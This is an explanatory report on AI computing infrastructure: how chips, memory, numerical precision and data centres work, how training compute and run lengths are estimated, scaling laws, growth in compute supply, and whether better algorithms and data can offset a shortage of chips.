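# Computing power and AI progress: chip manufacturing, export controls and national supercomputers

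## What is AI computing infrastructure?

AI computing infrastructure consists of the specialised processors that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence, the memory and networks that supply those processors with data, and the buildings that house, power and cool them. People in the field call its capacity *compute* and measure it as a stock of chips or as the number of arithmetic operations a job takes. A few firms make the chips, and private companies own most of them. Governments have responded by subsidising factories, restricting exports and building their own supercomputers, on the premise that computing power limits what an AI developer can do.

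### From training to use

A language model is a neural network, a series of layers that each do simple arithmetic on the output of the previous layer. The final output depends on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers that often run to billions or trillions, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). *Training* is the computation that sets these parameters. The developer feeds text through the network as tokens (words or parts of words), measures the error in the network's prediction of the next token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

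Developers call this stage pre-training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. Developers have been using more computing power for this later stage. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on Grok 4, released in July 2025, as on Grok 3.

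The unit for all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing, gives a rule of thumb for counting them. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two FLOP per parameter, one to multiply and one to add. Working backwards to find the corrections takes about twice as much again. So, for one pass through the data:

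training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6×10^24 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the estimate.

*Inference* is the computation a trained model performs each time it produces output. It involves only the forward pass, so the same model uses about 2×10^11 FLOP per token, a tiny fraction of the compute used in the training run. After 30 trillion tokens, however, inference has used as much compute as training did. If 300 million people each used 1,000 tokens a day, they would reach that total in 100 days.

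Research is a third use of computing power. Epoch AI's figures for training compute cover only the final run, not the earlier experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. A developer therefore needs much more hardware than the final training run of its best-known model requires.

### Inside an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built for large matrix calculations, the multiplications and additions that make up nearly all of a neural network's computation. The usual reference point is the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022, although newer chips have long since surpassed it.

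An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, as Epoch AI explains in a report on Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei. The logic die does the arithmetic. Thousands of tiny wires connect it to stacks of memory dies beside it, called *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM). How much arithmetic circuitry fits on a logic die depends partly on the *process node*, the generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means denser transistors. Nvidia and Huawei design their chips but rely on a *foundry*, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make the logic dies. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the leading one in China is SMIC.

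Memory matters as much as logic. To write an answer, a model has to read its parameters from memory again for every new token. A model with 100 billion parameters at one byte each has to read 100 gigabytes each time. The Ascend 950DT, the better version of Huawei's current chip, moves 4 terabytes a second, so each reading takes 25 milliseconds and a single conversation can get at most 40 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. The 950PR has the same logic but cheaper, slower memory that moves 1.6 terabytes a second, which lowers the limit to 16 tokens a second. Operators reduce the problem by serving many conversations with each reading, and Huawei intends the 950PR mainly for processing users' prompts, which needs more arithmetic for each byte moved.

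### Numerical precision

A computer stores a decimal number in a fixed number of bits, and more bits allow more digits. Sixty-four bits hold about sixteen significant digits, sixteen bits hold about three, and four bits can represent only sixteen different values.

Scientific simulation usually needs 64-bit numbers. A weather model repeatedly computes the state of the atmosphere from its state a moment earlier, so small rounding errors at one step carry into all the later ones. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers because each output depends on sums over so many parameters that no single one has to be exact. Before 2019, developers typically trained in 32 bits. They then moved to 16, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says 8-bit formats are now widely used for inference and for training at the major labs. The newest chips also have 4-bit modes.

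Lower precision is attractive because halving the bits in each number roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second. The H100 does about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and 2×10^15 at 8 bits. A speed given without its precision is therefore easy to misread. Huawei's 950DT also reaches 10^15, but at 8 bits, where it is half as fast as the H100.

Comparisons between AI clusters and traditional supercomputers can mislead in the same way. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed on High Performance Linpack, a 64-bit calculation. In notes on xAI's first Colossus cluster in Memphis, Lockwood estimates that its 100,000 GPUs would reach about 3.8×10^18 operations a second on that test. Their 16-bit ratings add up to roughly 10^20, about 26 times as much. Most of the gap comes from the difference in precision, though part of it is the ordinary difference between measured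 and rated speeds.

### Data centres and the H100-equivalent

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes tens of thousands of chips working on a single calculation. The chips need fast connections between them and a great deal of electricity, so developers house them in data centres. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them draw up to 70 megawatts. The whole site needs roughly twice that, because cooling, networking and other servers also use power. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 130 to 180 megawatts of grid supply for a 100,000-GPU cluster, and puts the capital cost at $3–5 billion.

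Sites use different chips, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of their computing power. Epoch AI converts chips into *H100-equivalents* by dividing a chip's rated 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on rated specifications and leaves out memory, networking and software. It probably overstates the usable computing power of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

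By this measure, the largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2, also in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put it at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. In August, when it had 1.1 million, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page estimated its capital cost at $35.8 billion and the power of its computing equipment at 946 megawatts.

### How long a training run takes

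Four numbers tie a training run to the hardware under it:

training compute = chips × time × rated speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the rated speed that a run achieves in practice. It is below 100% because the arithmetic units sit idle while data moves between memory and logic and between chips. Epoch AI's guide gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, while *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* reports 40–70% for frontier models.

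The formula is also one of the methods developers use to work out whether a model crosses the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which stricter rules apply. *Thomson* (2026), a report on two models for "sovereign AI", uses it this way. The larger model took 88,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's B200, for a total of 4.6×10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the threshold.

Grok 4 was a thousand times bigger. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5×10^26 FLOP. Take 100,000 H100s, each with a 16-bit rating of 0.99×10^15 operations a second, and assume 40% utilisation:

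100,000 × 0.99×10^15 × 0.4 = 3.96×10^19 operations per second

5×10^26 ÷ 3.96×10^19 = 1.26×10^7 seconds, or about 146 days

At 30% utilisation the same run would take 195 days, and at 50% it would take 117. The number of chips makes a far bigger difference:

| H100 chips | Time for 5×10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years |
| 53,000 | 9 months |
| 100,000 | 146 days |
| 1,500,000 | 10 days |

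The last row is optimistic, since communication between chips takes up more of the time as a cluster grows. The first row is more important because it shows how too few chips can put a given size of run out of reach. A developer with a tenth of the chips could in theory train for ten times as long, but in practice nobody would start a run as long as the one in that row. Epoch AI calculates that training for more than about nine months is a poor use of hardware, because algorithms and chips improve so quickly that a developer who started later, with better ones, would overtake the run already under way. The estimate is loose, with a range of 6 to 14 months. If nine months is the limit, a run of Grok 4's size needs at least 53,000 H100s, and a developer with 10,000 has to settle for a model with less than a fifth of the training compute.

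The 5×10^26 figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the actual run took 246 million H100-hours, or 102 days on 100,000 chips, which implies utilisation above 40%. Both numbers rely on vague public statements by xAI. Epoch AI marks the Grok 4 entry in its model table "Speculative", a label for entries whose least certain figure could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction.

Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary, but that reflects how little companies now disclose. Epoch's table has no compute figure for stronger models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so some later run has very probably used more than Grok 4.

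### Four ways to get access

A developer can get the use of such machines in four ways, and governments have a different hold on each.

A company that owns its chips decides what runs on them and for how long. Google and Meta mostly work this way, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The company must commit billions of dollars of capital before anyone knows what the resulting models will earn. Governments can influence this investment most directly through subsidies. A grant, tax credit or cheap loan can get a data centre or chip factory built when private money alone would not.

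*Buying* adds to that stock. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, as Epoch AI notes, so the buyer has to persuade a supplier to sell. If the supplier's government requires an export licence, the buyer also needs that government's approval. A refusal stops new deliveries, but the chips already in the buyer's data centres keep running.

*Renting* means using someone else's chips over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute this way; OpenAI's providers include Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours would have cost about $490 million to rent at around $2 an hour, a fraction of the price of building the cluster. But rental prices can rise, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that they had gone up by about 30% that year. By then, Anthropic had agreed to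 rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

Renting also makes export licences less effective. A customer in one country can use a machine in another without any chip crossing a border, so a rule about shipments does not by itself cover the arrangement. A government can always sign contracts for computing capacity like any other customer, for its own agencies or for researchers it wants to support.

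The fourth way is *an allotment of time on a public machine*. A state owns or funds a supercomputer, scientists apply with a proposal, and a committee awards them a number of hours, usually free of charge if they publish the results. Public ownership lets the government decide who may apply and for what purposes, more directly than any subsidy or licence does. However, the hours run out when the award ends, and all users share the capacity of one machine. A state without its own chip industry must also buy the processors from the same few suppliers as everyone else, and it may need an export licence if those suppliers are abroad.

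## How does more computing power speed up AI progress?

A developer that gets more chips can train a larger model, get more work out of the models it already has, or run more experiments to find better methods. The benefits of larger training runs are the easiest to predict.

### Larger training runs

The error that a training program tries to reduce is called the *loss*. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and developers average it over a large body of text. To find out how loss depends on compute, they train a series of models of the same design on the same kind of data, from small to large, and fit a curve to the results. The curve usually has this form:

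L = E + kC^(-γ)

In the formula L = E + kC^(-γ), L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, kC^(-γ), is the reducible error, where the constant k sets its size and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers call this formula a *scaling law*, although it summarises experiments and nobody has derived it from first principles. Better algorithms and data change its constants.

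Suppose the exponent γ is 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%. Halving the reducible error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. If γ were 0.15, ten times the compute would cut the reducible error by about 29% instead of 11%.

Small reductions in loss compound over a long text because the loss is an average per token. If E is 1.7 and the reducible error is 0.3, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss only from 2.00 to about 1.97. The model then gives the correct next token about 3% more probability on average. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the probability of the whole passage rises by a factor of more than 100 trillion.

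Errors compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 500-step task only 0.7% of the time. Suppose its errors per step fall in proportion to the reducible error. Training with 10,000 times the compute, roughly the growth in frontier training runs since 2020, would then cut the error rate per step by about a third, from 1% to 0.63%. The model would complete the task 4% of the time, about six times as often as before.

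Test scores can make steady progress look sudden. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They assumed that scores on each test follow an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when a model's ability matches the test's difficulty. The slope depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. The best models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year. On a test with a slope of 5, models improving steadily at that rate could score 2%, 20%, 80% and 98% in four successive years. Anyone who watched only this test would think progress had sped up sharply in the third year.

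Loss is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, however. It is an average over all kinds of text, while success at a task may depend on a few tokens. Errors per step need not fall in proportion to loss, although the 500-step example assumed that they do. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text. And a single scale of ability hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding test, while several did worse than predicted on a test that involves images.

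### More work from trained models

A trained model can use more compute on a question by writing more tokens before it answers. Reasoning models do this routinely, working through intermediate steps, checking them and sometimes starting again. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP to write a 500-token answer, and about a hundred times as much if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning.

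More computing power also lets a model attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give more than 99%. This works best where a program can check the answers, for instance by running tests on a piece of code. Otherwise, someone has to go through the answers to find a good one.

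Using more compute at inference, when a model is answering, can make up for a smaller training run. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, and it scored 2.09 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. The company's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released five months earlier, scored 2.16 at its high setting. Most of GPT-4.5's extra compute had gone into training, while o1-mini used more compute on each answer and had been trained to make use of it. The two models differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of inference.

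More chips also allow more copies of a model to work at once as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the compute produced over the following two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable current models, or billions based on cheaper ones. These agents could easily work more hours than all of America's knowledge workers do now, but that capacity doesn't guarantee there would be useful work for so many.

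AI agents need a lot of computing power because they work with long inputs, such as a large set of program files. The model has to process the whole input before it starts writing, and then reread its stored results from memory for every token it writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much this would reduce output if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, with 128,000 tokens of input.

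Epoch AI expected this capacity to grow by 3.4 times a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process was growing about tenfold. The comparison is rough because a token from a small model counts the same as one from a large model. If demand grows faster than supply by even roughly that much, prices for the best models will rise and everyday users will move to smaller ones.

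Capacity for running agents has since grown faster than estimated. In November 2026, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Li combined chip sales with a new index of how well each chip performs at inference. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much more than raw speed suggests.

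Memory probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, faster than their arithmetic capacity. Over a longer period, however, memory lagged behind. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that, among chips released from the mid-2000s through 2025, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Counting only FLOP can therefore misrepresent how much work a stock of chips can do, and for agents it recently understated the growth by nearly half.

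### More experiments

Researchers test a new training method on small models before using it on an expensive one. More compute lets them run more of these tests at once, or run them on models closer in size to the final one, where the results are more reliable. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes compute as essential for both these experiments and large training runs.

Suppose each experiment takes 1% of the compute of Grok 4's training run. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a developer with 100,000 H100s can finish one in about a day and a half, or 250 in a year. A developer with 10,000 H100s needs two weeks for each and can run 25 in a year. The second developer can still choose its experiments well, but it will discover its mistakes much more slowly.

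The returns diminish here too. Researchers try their best ideas first, and people have to think of new ones and interpret the results. AI may take over some of that work. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices the company charges customers. The computing power that runs these agents is hard to classify as either research or inference, because the agents are trained models whose output goes into making the next model.

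OpenAI's spending gives the best evidence of how a developer divides its compute. Media reports put its cloud computing bill for 2025 at $16 billion, according to Epoch AI. If the company spent $9 billion of that on research and development, as projected, a little over half the bill went to research and development and most of the rest went to serving users.

Final training runs probably made up a small part of OpenAI's research budget. A run of Grok 4's size, at the rental cost of $490 million given earlier, would take a twentieth of it. OpenAI may have done several large runs, but even ten of that size would have used only half the budget. Most of the money not spent on final runs must have gone to experiments, failed or unreleased models, and other research work.

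Google and Meta divide their chips among a wider range of businesses. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, shares the other half with internal uses such as recommendation systems. By outside estimates, Meta split its compute in mid-2025 roughly equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI therefore estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

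A developer short of chips must choose between serving users, which brings in revenue now, and running research experiments, which may lead to a better model later. Cutting experiments does less visible harm at first, because the effect appears only when the next model is late or disappointing.

### Growth in compute and in supply

Epoch AI publishes the most widely used figures on how quickly all this is growing. The table gives its numbers as of November 2026.

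| Quantity | Growth | How Epoch AI measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× a year since 2020 | Estimated FLOP for the top five models over time |
| New AI computing capacity | 2.5× a year since 2024 | Chips sold each quarter, weighted by their computing power |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year since 2023 | Computing power bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips, after inflation |
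| Capability of the best models | 14 points a year since September 2024 | Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests |

Training compute grows by an estimated 4 to 6 times a year (90% range), and most of that growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise about 3.5 times a year, and each dollar buys about 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, which together give growth of 5.2 times a year. Performance per dollar improves in bursts. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

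The capability index uses Ho and colleagues' method with newer data and a different scale, so a point has no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a score of 154 for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later. The 20-point difference is well above the usual 14.

Training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If new sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to that rate.

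The world will not run out of chips for a single training run any time soon. A run of Grok 4's size would occupy 0.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. If the computing power used in runs of the same length grew fivefold each year and the total stock of chips grew 2.5-fold, the share would double every year and reach 100% in a little under eight years.

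Developers would reach this limit earlier, because they also need chips to serve users and run experiments. OpenAI's total computing power has grown about fourfold a year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world total.

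Forecasts of very fast growth in one company's computing power often include a one-off gain in its share of the world's stock. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's compute would grow 40-fold by December 2027, with about tenfold growth in the world's stock and a roughly fourfold increase in the company's share. A company can increase its share from 5% to 20%, but it cannot keep repeating a gain of that size.

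For the leading developers' compute to keep growing fourfold a year after that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy. Otherwise training runs would have to grow more slowly. In the earlier example, with γ at 0.05, fivefold annual growth in compute cuts the reducible error by 7.7% a year, while 2.5-fold growth cuts it by 4.5%. A drop from the first rate to the second would therefore slow progress from scale by about two-fifths.

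### Electricity and construction

AI chips can't be used until they are installed in a building with power and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if chips took three months to go from sale to operation, and only 12 million if they took six. Even with the shorter delay, the 4 million not yet running were more than twice as many as OpenAI had in total. The delay has been getting shorter at some companies. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by late that year.

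Those delays apply only if the building already exists. A data centre with a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Amazon built one such site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. An earlier Epoch AI summary put it at about 1.1 gigawatts, with computing power equivalent to 700,000 H100 chips and a capital cost of $35 billion.

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It has forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, the company needs about ten more gigawatts in two years. Construction of any new gigawatt site in the plan had to start by about the end of 2025.

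A developer whose income suddenly rises needs about two years to turn the money into a new site. Until then, it has to outbid other companies for existing capacity, as Anthropic did when it rented the Colossus data centres. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. In the short run, some of that money raises prices and some moves chips from one developer to another, so the world's total compute grows by less than spending does.

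Newer chips do more computation with the same amount of electricity. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that performance per watt had improved faster than performance per dollar. Despite these gains, companies still need new sites. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's planned Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026. If no larger site opens first, the record's doubling time will by then have lengthened to about eleven months.

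Overall, chips seem to be a tighter limit than construction. Li and Bye base their forecast on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which they regard as the bottleneck in making AI hardware, and say construction could delay the use of that hardware. Construction could still become the main constraint in a country that can buy all the chips it wants but takes many years to approve a power connection.

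### How much of the progress comes from compute?

Compute and capability have risen together, but so have budgets, research staff, data and the quality of algorithms. Successful models also lead to more compute, because they earn money that buys more chips. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. Its compute spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion to $6 billion in the following quarter.

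The best evidence that compute itself matters comes from the experiments behind scaling laws. Researchers hold the model design and the kind of data constant and increase the size of the training run, and the loss falls along a predictable curve. A similar test for inference gives the same reasoning model more tokens to work with. These experiments show that compute has an effect, but they cannot show how much of the industry's overall progress it accounts for, because outside the experiments everything else changes too.

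The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Training compute grew about fivefold a year throughout, so faster growth in the size of training runs cannot explain the acceleration. Developers were using their compute differently, with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The evidence is incomplete because companies have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025. The timing is also uncertain. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, while another measure, based on the length of tasks models can complete, puts it in October.

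Comparisons between companies also suggest that having more compute doesn't guarantee a lead. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, nearly all insiders agreed in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, above all in coding agents. Yet Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI's at 1.9, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Meta was still trying to catch up even though it owned more computing power than OpenAI rented, but it used much of that power for other purposes.

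The scaling law makes this less surprising. With γ at 0.05, a developer with 2.5 times less training compute ends up with about 5% more reducible error, which better data or methods can outweigh. With 100 times less compute, the reducible error is 26% higher, which is much harder to make up. Comparing the leading American companies is therefore a poor way to judge how a developer with a small fraction of their compute would do. Export controls on China provide a better, though imperfect, test.

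AI itself may also be speeding up progress, since developers now use models to help build the next ones. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speedup in AI research and development from end to end. AI was taking over some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

If that is right, the gains up to then came mainly from other sources, but the finding does not show how much came from compute rather than staff, data or better methods. Google also published the finding in a safety report, where evidence that AI was rapidly improving itself would have raised awkward questions.

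A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, emphasised a different factor. In a Financial Times interview summarised in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he called AI systems that help to build their successors a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 models. Google had released three more of those models by then, so some of the change may have come after the report. Even if such systems were the main cause of the improvement, compute would still matter, because AI systems that write code, generate training data and debug new models need a great deal of inference, and Google DeepMind would have needed the chips to run them.

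## Can better algorithms make up for a shortage of chips?

A developer that can't get more chips can try to train an equally good model with less computation. If a new method reaches with 10^24 FLOP a result that used to take 10^25, it is worth as much as having ten times the chips. Researchers call this factor the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance. A new method with gain f(C) reaches the same level with

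C / f(C)

The gain, f(C), depends on the amount of compute, C, because a method can save more at one scale than at another. If f(C) is 10 at every scale, a university group and a company with 100,000 chips benefit equally. If it rises with C, the method helps the company more than it helps anyone who is short of chips.

### Where past gains came from

In 2024 a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared hundreds of older language models and estimated that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold each year. By that estimate, algorithms had improved far faster than hardware.

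In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find those gains by experiment. They started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They put older components back one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. It needed 1.17 times as much with an older activation function, 1.44 times with an older way of representing word order, and 1.87 times with an older method of rescaling the network's internal values. Changing the schedule for adjusting the learning rate made almost no difference.

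Multiplying such gains together exaggerates the total, probably because an old part does worse in a new model than it did in the model it came from. Multiplied together and combined with the Transformer's own advantage, the gains would give a 21.7× improvement over the LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced from 2017 onwards, but the measured improvement was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they couldn't test: 2× for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to about 76×, which still left a factor of 290 unexplained.

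They found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the models. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The reducible error fell with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. To bring that error down to 3.4, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To bring it down to 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Setting the two curves equal shows how the gain grows with the LSTM's compute:

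f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. But a Transformer with its main components reverted to early designs had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the later refinements gave roughly the same gain at every size.

The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting how developers split compute between parameters and training data. The guidance from 2020 was to spend most of any extra compute on parameters. With ten times the compute, developers would use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. The Chinchilla paper of 2022 showed that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Following the old advice wasted little compute in small models but a lot in large ones.

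Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that amount of compute, the Transformer gave a gain of 352×, the corrected balance 3.7× and everything else 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which they used because gains multiply. The total is smaller than the original 22,000× by a factor of 6.5.

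The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and, at 40 tokens per parameter, used about 2×10^17 FLOP, while the 2023 figure is some 65,000 times higher. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, although the same two changes still accounted for most of it. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap between the architectures. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least among small models, but they only weakly support an estimate of how large it was by 2023.

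### What a developer with little compute gains

Based on the fitted exponents, a developer with a hundredth of a rival's compute would have 36% more reducible error than the rival if both used LSTMs, and 53% more if both used Transformers. Transformers improved everyone's models, but they also made a shortage of chips a greater disadvantage.

At very small scales, algorithms may even have improved more slowly than hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20× at 10^16 FLOP, while ten years of Moore's law would have given 32×. But few developers now work at that scale. The larger Thomson model, at a twentieth of the EU's threshold, used tens of millions of times as much compute, and its developers could use Transformers and the corrected balance like everyone else. Whether the next improvements will also favour large scale remains an open question for them.

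Past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to whether better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. In one hypothetical case, a developer trains the same kind of Transformer every year with steadily more compute. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The apparent improvement arises only because the developer keeps buying chips.

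A shortage of chips can also stop a developer from finding better algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a review of past work found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Small tests can also be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small models and failed in large ones.

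If growing compute increases the gains from a few known methods, limits on chips will also slow measured algorithmic progress, while limits on research alone would slow it much less. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls the history moderate evidence that attempts to restrain algorithmic progress without limiting compute will fail.

### Better data and different incentives

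Much of what looks like algorithmic progress may be better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, since comparing losses would have been unfair to models trained on different text. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data was worth a 12.0× increase in compute, and switching recipes was worth 3.7×. These gains partly overlap, so together they came to about 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year, rather than the 44× that multiplying them would give.

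The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers used a trained classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model. A developer with few chips can download such a collection as easily as anyone else. That developer may benefit more, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. But filtering can only select from text that already exists, and Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or text written by paid experts.

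Some of the best data takes a lot of compute to produce. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation lets developers come close to a leading model with little additional compute, but only after someone has trained that model.

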